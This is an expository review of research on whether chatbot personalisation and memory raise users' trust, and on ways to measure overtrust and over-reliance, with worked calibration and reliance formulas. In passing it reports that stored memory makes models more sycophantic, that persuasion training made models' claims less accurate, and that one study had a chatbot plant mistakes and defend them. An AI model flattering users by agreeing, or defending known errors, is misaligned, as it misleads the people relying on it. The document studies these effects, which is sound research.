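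The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone but presented them in one of four ways. The plain version gave only the arguments. The tailored version said it would explain them using the participant's background, then drew analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. The warm version added praise and emojis, and the last was both tailored and warm.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the reduction about 7 points smaller. Combining them made it only 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

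The effects of tailoring and warmth may not hold up if the experiment is repeated. Each was about 0.15 standard deviations on its own, but by the researchers' calculations, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.20 or more. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and neither effect was significant on its own when the analysis accounted for length and readability. The safest conclusion is that tailoring did not make the assistant more persuasive.

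It had no detectable effect on decisions either. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Each group had only about 70 such people, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. Trust in the assistant did not differ detectably between versions, and there was no sign that tailoring or warmth worked by changing trust.

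Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment doesn't establish this because the assistant always spoke last. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

An assistant can use what it knows about someone to frame an argument in their terms or to reach a better answer. When the woman with the sore knee asks about ibuprofen, an assistant could explain the risks by comparing them to overtraining for a half-marathon, which makes the answer more familiar but no more accurate. If the assistant remembers her blood pressure tablets and changes its advice, she has a good reason to give the answer more weight. The flood experiment tested only personalised framing.

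Changing the content may have more influence. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues that matched an AI system's explanations to the criteria people used in their own decisions. The matching increased people's agreement with the system's advice in two of three tasks.

### Political persuasion with and without personal data

The largest experiments on personalisation concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Personalisation mattered less, and Akbulut and colleagues describe its effect as small, whether the researchers put personal details in the prompt or trained the model to use them.

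The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A user who judged chatbots by how convincing they were would therefore have trusted some of the least accurate models most.

Other studies have found that personalisation helps. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, describe debates organised by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 argued with people about political and social questions. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement were 81.7% higher than a human debater's. But the comparison was with a human, so the figure combines the effect of the personal information with any advantage GPT-4 already had.

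In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones, and also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. This is good evidence that matching a message to its reader can make it more persuasive. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot's memory makes people believe its answers, because the messages were short written appeals meant to sell or persuade, not conversations.

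Experiments by Lin and colleagues show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalisation. As Yazan and colleagues recount, chatbots in the first three experiments tailored their political arguments to what participants had told them, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a group that received untailored arguments and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored arguments. A study by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, has a similar limitation to the first three experiments because every conversation intended to change a belief was personalised.

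### When the chatbot shares the user's opinions

Agreement has a clearer effect on trust than memory does. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people in the UK talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. They randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the proposal, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. The instructions contained nothing about the participant, so the model matched the participant's opinion or personality only by chance.

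People trusted the model more when its opinion matched theirs (a standardised effect of 0.22), and they also found it warmer and more competent. Matching their personality did not help. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

Participants also found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that difference may be statistical, because people who give a strong opinion in one questionnaire often give a milder one in the next. This would look like persuasion if the model had argued the other side. Without a comparison group that answered twice but talked to no model, it's hard to tell how much this contributed. Even so, how persuasive people found a chatbot was a poor guide to how much it had changed their minds.

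Memory could increase trust in a chatbot without improving its answers. Stored notes make models more likely to agree with their users, as the earlier tests of sycophancy found, and people trust a model more when it agrees with them. Nobody has tested this whole sequence in one experiment. Yazan and colleagues' assistant didn't know what the participant had decided, so it could not adjust its position to match. Akbulut and colleagues note that sycophancy might strengthen the effects of personalisation, but they did not vary it.

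### When the chatbot has access to private information

Some people trust a system less because of what it knows. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected real personal information from 450 people in the US, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An AI agent then wrote messages on each person's behalf in a simulated work meeting or a family discussion about a holiday.

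When people had to approve every message, they trusted an agent with access to all their information 0.97 points less than an agent with none, and 0.88 points less than an agent that could see only what they were willing to share. The loss of trust therefore seems to have come from access to information they didn't want to share, not from personalisation in general. But the information they were willing to share didn't raise trust either, since people trusted an agent that had it about as much as one that knew nothing about them.

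Trust dropped less when the agent worked by itself but stopped to ask for approval whenever it detected something sensitive. People felt more in control this way than when they had to approve every message.

In this experiment, trust was closely tied to privacy. But someone might believe a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and still not want it to write to her family, or tell it everything while doubting its medical knowledge. Studies can seem to disagree when some use "trust" to mean belief in a chatbot's answers and others use it to mean comfort with letting it handle private matters.

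### Other reasons the studies disagree

Personalisation can also affect one outcome but not another within a single study. Tailoring changed people's confidence in the flood experts, but Yazan and colleagues detected no effect on people's decisions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, chatbots with memory seemed more like friends but no more helpful. Users of the smart ring praised the personalisation but didn't rate the recommendations higher. Personalisation seems to affect how people feel about a chatbot more readily than whether they follow its advice, so a study that measures only feelings is more likely to report an effect.

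Length of use explains less of the difference in results. Personalisation increased persuasion in experiments that used short debates or single messages, whereas the trials lasting five days and four weeks found almost no effect on how useful people thought the chatbot was. If trust in a personalised chatbot grew steadily with use, some sign of it should have appeared within a month. It could still appear later, for example after the chatbot remembers something important that the user had forgotten.

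The type of personal data may matter, but the evidence is thin. In the DeepMind trial, only the memory chatbot led people to accept more plausible suggestions, while only the questionnaire chatbot had the faster rise in advice uptake. The trial measured so many outcomes that a few such differences could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Kirk's group in which people preferred responses from models trained on their preferences to responses from models that had only received information about them in the prompt. Most of the experiments on trust put the information in the prompt, as current memory features do, and trained models might have had a larger effect. However, people can prefer a response without trusting it more.

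Another possible reason is the strength of people's existing opinions. According to Yazan and colleagues, personalisation helped in Salvi's debates when people's opinions were weak or moderate, but not when they were strong. Participants in the flood experiment had no opinion beforehand, so by this account tailoring should have worked on them, but it didn't. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the kind of information the models had.

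Differences in stakes can't explain much, because the stakes were low in almost every study. The flood was fictional, and everyone in the DeepMind trial got the small bonus regardless of how they did. The relationship problems were real, but the researchers did not follow up on whether the advice worked.

### What the experiments leave untested

In the longest randomised trial, the chatbot had four weeks of short conversations with each user. A chatbot connected to someone's email, photos and bank account may have years of records. Akbulut and colleagues name email archives, browsing history and calendars as sources they did not test. More data might increase trust because the chatbot gets more things right, or reduce it because users find the access intrusive.

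The DeepMind trial also avoided the moments most likely to impress a user, because it told the personalised chatbots to use personal information subtly, without mentioning that they had it or speculating about the user. A commercial assistant might instead tell the woman, correctly, that she seems to dread phone calls, although she has never said so. Such a guess could affect her confidence in the assistant more than a tactful reference to yesterday's conversation. Naito and Shirado's chatbot claimed after a short chat to know what people would do. This had no detectable effect, but the chatbot had no real records to draw on.

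The largest gap in the evidence concerns high-stakes decisions. None of these experiments randomly varied a chatbot's memory and then observed whether people took a medicine, moved their savings or ignored a doctor. People might check the advice more carefully when a mistake could hurt them, but they might also rely more on a familiar assistant when they are frightened or short of time.

The experiments also assigned people to a chatbot, whereas real users can choose whether to connect their data. Those who do may trust the system more to begin with, and may be the most affected when it makes a correct remark. The average effect could be near zero even if the effect on these users is larger.

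A chatbot that knows more about its user may deserve more trust on some questions, so even a clear rise in trust would not have been evidence of overtrust. To identify overtrust, researchers would need to compare how often participants thought the chatbot was right with how often it was, and none of these studies reports both.

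## Measuring whether confidence and reliance match accuracy

Researchers can measure overtrust and over-reliance in several ways, which can give very different results. In an example below, two published ways of counting over-reliance give 67% and 23% for the same decisions by the same user.

### Trust questionnaires

The simplest measure of belief is a questionnaire. People rate statements such as "I can rely on this system", often from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings:

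trust score = sum of the ratings ÷ number of statements

A user who answers four trust questions with 4, 5, 4 and 3 has an average trust score of 4.0. That score can't show whether she trusts the assistant too much, because it doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. Users could give the same score to an assistant that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. The score is more useful for comparing two groups with equally accurate assistants, although it still won't show which group is closer to the right amount of trust.

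Asking users for the percentage chance that each answer is right avoids the problem of scale, because researchers can compare that percentage directly with the assistant's accuracy. These reports may still be imperfect. For instance, a user who rounds her estimates can give the same number even after her confidence changes.

### Four ways to score the same twenty answers

Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions and gets 14 right. The user estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Her confidence averages about 86% on the right answers and 83% on the wrong ones.

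| User's confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +10 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +20 points |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | −10 points |
| 100% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +40 points |
| **All answers** | **20** | **14** | **70%** | **+15 points** |

**Mean overconfidence** is the difference in the last row:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 85% − 70% = 15 points

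Average confidence minus accuracy is the most direct measure of overtrust, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a user put 100% confidence in half of the answers and 40% in the rest, and 70% of each half were right, her measured overconfidence would be zero even though her confidence differed from accuracy by 30 points in each half.

**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, prevents this by ignoring the direction of each error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

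ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × size of the gap)

Here each bin holds a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is (10 + 20 + 10 + 40) ÷ 4, or 20 points. It is higher than the mean overconfidence because the user was underconfident at 90%. You can't tell from the ECE alone whether she trusted the assistant too much or too little.

ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins, and bins with few answers are noisy. If a user's 70% confidence is exactly right, but she gives it to only five answers, chance alone will move her observed accuracy an average of 17 points away from 70%. Much of the 20-point ECE could therefore be noise.

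**The Brier score** needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and averages the squared distance from the user's confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect score is zero. The user scores 0.235, and almost half of that comes from the two wrong answers she was 100% confident in. Someone who said 70% every time would score better, at 0.21, despite having no idea which answers were wrong.

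*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. But the score alone doesn't show whether a poor result comes from calibration or discrimination. In this example, the score splits exactly into three parts: 0.21 for the difficulty of predicting whether answers are right when 70% of them are, plus 0.055 for poor calibration, minus 0.03 for the small amount of discrimination the user shows.

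**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer received more confidence + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 14 right answers with each of the six wrong ones gives 84 pairs. The user was more confident in the right answer in 38 pairs and equally confident in both answers in 18. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 47 ÷ 84, or 0.56. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1, so this user can barely tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

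AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If the user lowered every rating by 40 points, her AUC would still be 0.56, but she would be 25 points underconfident.

### Why good calibration is not enough

The same measures work for a model's own confidence and show how separate calibration and discrimination are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) scores 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 296 (53%) were correct. The researchers first took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own output, then rescaled those probabilities to make them less extreme.

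| GPT-4.1's confidence | Mean overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original probabilities | +0.438 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.644 |
| Rescaled probabilities | −0.003 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.623 |

Rescaling removed almost all of the average overconfidence but did not help separate right decisions from wrong ones. The Brier score improved to 0.271, which is still worse than the 0.249 that a constant confidence of 53% would give.

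*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model whose confidence discriminates only weakly between correct and incorrect answers. The model has an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, which is close to the average in published studies. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Similarly, a user with well-calibrated confidence would have to ignore much of the assistant's good advice to avoid most of its errors.

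### What users can tell from an explanation

A model may have useful information about its reliability that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss by comparing models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who saw only the answers and the models' explanations.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For multiple choice, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 US adults each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

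The table shows these results along with those of a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanation | Users, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
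| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the model. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the answers.

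The calibration gap varied more. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because people were overconfident, but small for GPT-4o mini.

The choice of questions may account for some of the overconfidence. To cover all levels of model confidence evenly, Steyvers and colleagues included more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who expected 85% would have been correct about trivia in general but 22 points overconfident in the experiment. The selection can't explain much of the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

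### Longer explanations and more honest ones

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long explanations from GPT-3.5 were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure". People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. A chatbot that gives the woman three paragraphs about ibuprofen may therefore make her more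 confident without making her better at noticing a mistake.

The improvement from matched wording comes from a simulation, not from models choosing their wording according to how sure they were. Different people saw the same question with wording that expressed different levels of certainty, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording fit the model's confidence. They also used the results to choose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", which tends to make the method look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, a smaller improvement but still better than ordinary explanations.

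In a third experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, which made the wording less formulaic. Matching again improved both calibration and discrimination.

Better judgement about the models did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't change this, because people who recognised a doubtful answer had no better answer to give. Outside the experiment, the woman could respond to "I am not sure" by asking a pharmacist.

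All three models are now more than two years old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Users' overconfidence could be smaller today, or larger if their expectations have risen faster than accuracy. Later research has focused on getting models to express confidence well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tests the confidence implied by the wording of a wide range of newer models, and *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication* studies models trained to report their confidence as a number.

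*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, on average across five models, the wording of answers was still a weaker guide to correctness than signals such as the probabilities of the model's words. Its method rewrites answers so that the wording expresses better-calibrated confidence. Language models acting as readers recovered the intended level of confidence very accurately, with rank correlations above 0.9, but this is weaker evidence of what people would understand than Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

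### Counting what people do with advice

Most measures of reliance depend on what the person would have answered alone. Researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask for a final answer. Suppose another user does this with 20 two-option questions, and the assistant is again right on 14.

| First answer | Assistant's advice | Questions | What the user did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
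| Right | Right | 6 | Kept all 6 answers |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Switched on 6, kept 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Switched on 3, kept 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Kept the answer |

The user got 11 questions right alone and 14 right with advice. The usual measures describe her behaviour like this:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 16/20 = 0.80 |
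| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Over-reliance | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Under-reliance | final answers that go against right advice ÷ all right advice | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected by right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 6/8 = 0.75 |
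| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Agreement is the weakest of these as a measure of influence, because the user had already given the same answer as the assistant on seven of the 16 questions where she ended up agreeing with it. The switch fraction excludes those seven but does not distinguish between switching to a right answer and switching to a wrong one.

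For numerical answers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the woman thinks her student loan will take ten years to repay, the assistant says six, and she settles on seven, the weight is (7 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her answer. It is undefined when her first answer equals the advice.

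Over-reliance and under-reliance do take accuracy into account, but definitions vary. The version in the table counts the question on which the user had already made the same mistake as the assistant as over-reliance. The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts only right answers that users changed to wrong ones on the assistant's advice, and divides them by all initial disagreements. That gives 3 ÷ 13, or 23%, instead of 67%. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, so two studies can report very different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically.

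Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure the two skills separately. This user was fairly good at accepting corrections (0.75) and poor at keeping a right answer (0.40). Someone who always follows the advice would score 1 and 0, and someone who never does would score 0 and 1.

Adding the two scores gives a simple check of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. If the person follows both equally often, the scores add up to 1, whatever that rate is. This user's scores add up to 1.15, because she switched in response to 75% of the right advice she disagreed with and 60% of the wrong advice. Those percentages come from only eight and five questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

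Measuring whether reliance matches accuracy can reveal effects that people's impressions would not. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared different explanations of an AI system's advice in a study of 274 people. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret, but people who received them relied more on wrong advice.

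### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Researchers commonly define reliance as appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition mixes up how often people follow advice with how well they tell good advice from bad.

Under the usual definition, following an assistant's wrong advice counts as over-reliance even if the decision was sensible at the time. If the assistant has a 90% chance of being right about a drug and the user's own guess has a 50% chance, the user should follow the assistant. One time in ten, the assistant will be wrong and that decision will count as over-reliance.

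The mix-up can lead researchers to contradictory conclusions. People who get AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more. But researchers who look for the source of the lost accuracy often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

Guo and colleagues define reliance without mentioning correctness:

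reliance level = chance of following the AI when its answer differs from the person's own

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal one. To find out how much this costs, they calculate four scores, which for the user with 20 questions are:

| | Right answers out of 20 |
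| --- | --- |
| *Baseline*: always follow the assistant or never follow it, whichever is better | 14 |
| *Benchmark*: make the best choice on each question | 19 |
| *Constrained benchmark*: make the best choices while following the assistant as often as the user did | 18 |
| *Actual score* | 14 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on eight of the 13 disagreements and scores 19, missing only the question that both got wrong. The user followed it on nine. Even with perfect judgement, following it nine times means accepting one piece of wrong advice, which brings the best possible score down to 18. The framework divides the user's shortfall into two parts:

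reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (19 − 18) ÷ (19 − 14) = 0.20

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (18 − 14) ÷ (19 − 14) = 0.80

The user over-relied only slightly. Four-fifths of her loss came from following the assistant on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust it less would not fix that. She would need to know which answers to doubt.

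No real user could be expected to score 19, because this calculation picks the better answer with hindsight. Guo and colleagues use this version as an upper limit. They also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking whether the person or the AI did better in each group. They report that their conclusions held with both limits.

### Three experiments reconsidered

Applying the framework to published data changed the interpretation of several results. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of its advice didn't improve their results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of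 the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using their answers. The best strategy was nearly always to accept the AI's advice, so the experiment could show little about whether people and AI do better together than either does alone.

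In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. Those who predicted first had a reliance level closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People rarely write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot, so experiments that require one may underestimate how much people over-rely on chatbots in everyday use.

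The framework works best when the choice is between two definite answers. It doesn't cover people who combine the AI's answer with their own, and it doesn't show whether poor discrimination comes from misjudging the AI or oneself.

### What studies measure in practice

Researchers haven't settled on a common set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found 22.

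| Measure | Studies that used it, out of 22 |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |

The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the table probably overstates how common the more informative measures are in the field.

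More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance. Measuring only over-reliance can make an intervention look better than it is. For example, a warning that led people to reject all advice, good and bad, would reduce over-reliance to zero and look like a success.

Ten of the 22 studies judged reliance by the final decision alone, and ten used the approach behind relative AI reliance and self-reliance. The other two measured whether the AI moved people towards right or wrong answers overall. Casolin and colleagues give the formula for one such measure, the automation bias ratio. It divides the odds that advice changes a right answer to a wrong one by the odds that the person keeps a right answer despite the advice. For the user with 20 questions, the ratio is (3/17) ÷ (2/18), or about 1.6. A value above 1 means wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it.

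Even the formulas are not always reliable. The review prints the weight of advice upside down, and its formula for relative self-reliance is garbled.

The experiments also differ from everyday chatbot use. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited crowd workers or other non-experts, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most used tasks with a few fixed options and a known right answer, and treated each decision separately instead of tracking reliance over time.

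### Looking for over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

A conversation with a chatbot rarely has a clear first answer, a single piece of advice and a final decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone may adopt one sentence of a reply, reject the next and accept the general direction of both. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final work, whether users open its sources, and whether they achieve their goal.

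These are imperfect signs of over-reliance, since copied text may be correct and a good outcome may be luck. The measures must be adapted further for claims about the user herself, because she may be the only person who knows the right answer.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to detect over-reliance from how people use a chatbot. They gave 77 people, recruited through two universities, three tasks and a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make plausible mistakes, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and to defend them if challenged.

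For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was the share of these mistakes that ended up in a participant's work. For the survival task, it was how much worse people ranked the items with the chatbot than without it. Meanwhile, a browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar ones. They found 18 groups in which over-reliance was significantly high or low, and described five patterns:

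| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summary and trip | No distinctive pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Survival ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items on their own |
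| Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Made small, precise edits |
| Survival ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

The last pattern is the most surprising, because questioning an answer seems like a way to check it. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed, and it persuaded them that it was right. Asking the same chatbot again gave these participants more of its reasoning but no independent evidence. But only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot had been instructed not to back down.

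Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a model that could predict over-reliance. They also gave every segment of a person's recording the score for the whole task, so the results can't show that a particular burst of copying led the person to miss a mistake. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and someone short of time might copy text without believing it. Low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour.

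Recordings like these would still be useful to a company because it could collect them without interrupting anyone to ask for a first answer or a percentage. But they don't show whether the chatbot was right. The researchers could recognise over-reliance only because they had planted the mistakes. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs from an accurate chatbot may be relying on it about as much as she should.

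## Testing calibration when the questions are about the user

The usual measures of calibration require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person being tested. When a chatbot makes claims about its user, she both supplies the correct answer and judges whether the chatbot matched it, so the chatbot looks accurate if she judges generously. Different users also get different claims, some much easier to get right than others. Seeing a prediction before she answers may also change the user's answer.

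A user's confidence in the assistant's predictions is also hard to measure. Once the assistant has told her that she dreads phone calls, for example, she knows whether it is right, so researchers have to ask her how likely it is to be right, as a percentage, before she sees the prediction.

### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

The clearest evidence that predictions change answers comes from systems that predict how much someone will like a film or programme. *Is seeing believing?*, by Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), found that people re-rating films shifted their ratings towards the predicted rating shown beside the film when it was too high or too low. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) extended this finding to things people had just seen or read. The figures are in an earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring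 Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011).

In one experiment, everyone watched the same sitcom episode. Some people first read that a system predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The first group's average rating was 3.48 and the second's was 2.78, compared with 3.22 for people who saw no number. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap between the two groups' averages shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer significant.

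In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions from a real recommendation system, some of which the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point of shift. A prediction raised by 1.5 points therefore raised people's ratings by about half a point, and so looked only about one point too high.

It is less clear that showing unaltered predictions makes a system look much better. The gap between people's ratings and the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.97 when they saw the unaltered prediction and 1.07 when they saw none. For television programmes, seeing the prediction made no difference.

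### Sealing the prediction

The simplest remedy is to store a dated prediction before the user answers and keep it hidden until afterwards. Peng and colleagues did something close to this when they compared people's answers to new questions with their digital twins' answers. The question has to be specific enough to score, such as "Will you go running on Thursday?" Almost anyone would say yes to "Do you sometimes struggle with motivation?", so predicting that answer correctly shows little. For questions about behaviour, a calendar or a running app can sometimes replace the user's own report.

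Participants know that a sealed prediction exists even though they can't see it. Naito and Shirado told participants that the AI's prediction was fixed and hidden, and just believing it existed changed what many of them chose. Participants have to know about the predictions to consent to them, so every group in an experiment should receive the same explanation.

Researchers must also separate predictions from facts the user has already supplied. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things like a birthday gift or a description of the person's apartment. An independent model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted 143,616 claims in the responses by how well the three facts supported them:

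| Type of claim | Average share |
| --- | --- |
| Restates what the person said | 26% |
| Reasonable inference | about 32% |
| Stereotype | 11% |
| No basis | 31% |

Restated facts shouldn't count as predictions. The other labels describe evidence, not truth. A claim with no basis can still be right by luck.

The assistant under test should not do this sorting. Qwen3-8B classified only 13% of its own claims as stereotyped or baseless, while the independent model classified 49% of them that way. On a sample of 400 claims, the independent model's judgment of whether a claim went too far matched a human's 95% of the time.

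### Picking one's own profile from among others

High accuracy ratings, like those for the chatbot profiles in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, can't show whether a description would fit a stranger just as well. The paper calls validation against a self-report questionnaire "inherently circular". A harder test is to mix the user's description with other people's and ask her to pick out her own.

The best-known example is an experiment by the physicist Carlson, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), which *Nature* published in 1985. Astrologers wrote personality descriptions of volunteers from charts of the planets' positions at their birth. Each volunteer then tried to pick their own description from a set of three, where the other two belonged to randomly chosen participants. A professor kept the list linking names to code numbers, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew whose description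 was whose. The descriptions left out ages and astrological terms that could have given the answer away.

Carlson gave the same three descriptions to a matched control, someone with the same star sign but born at least three years earlier or later. None of the three had been written for the control. If some descriptions were more flattering, controls would choose them too.

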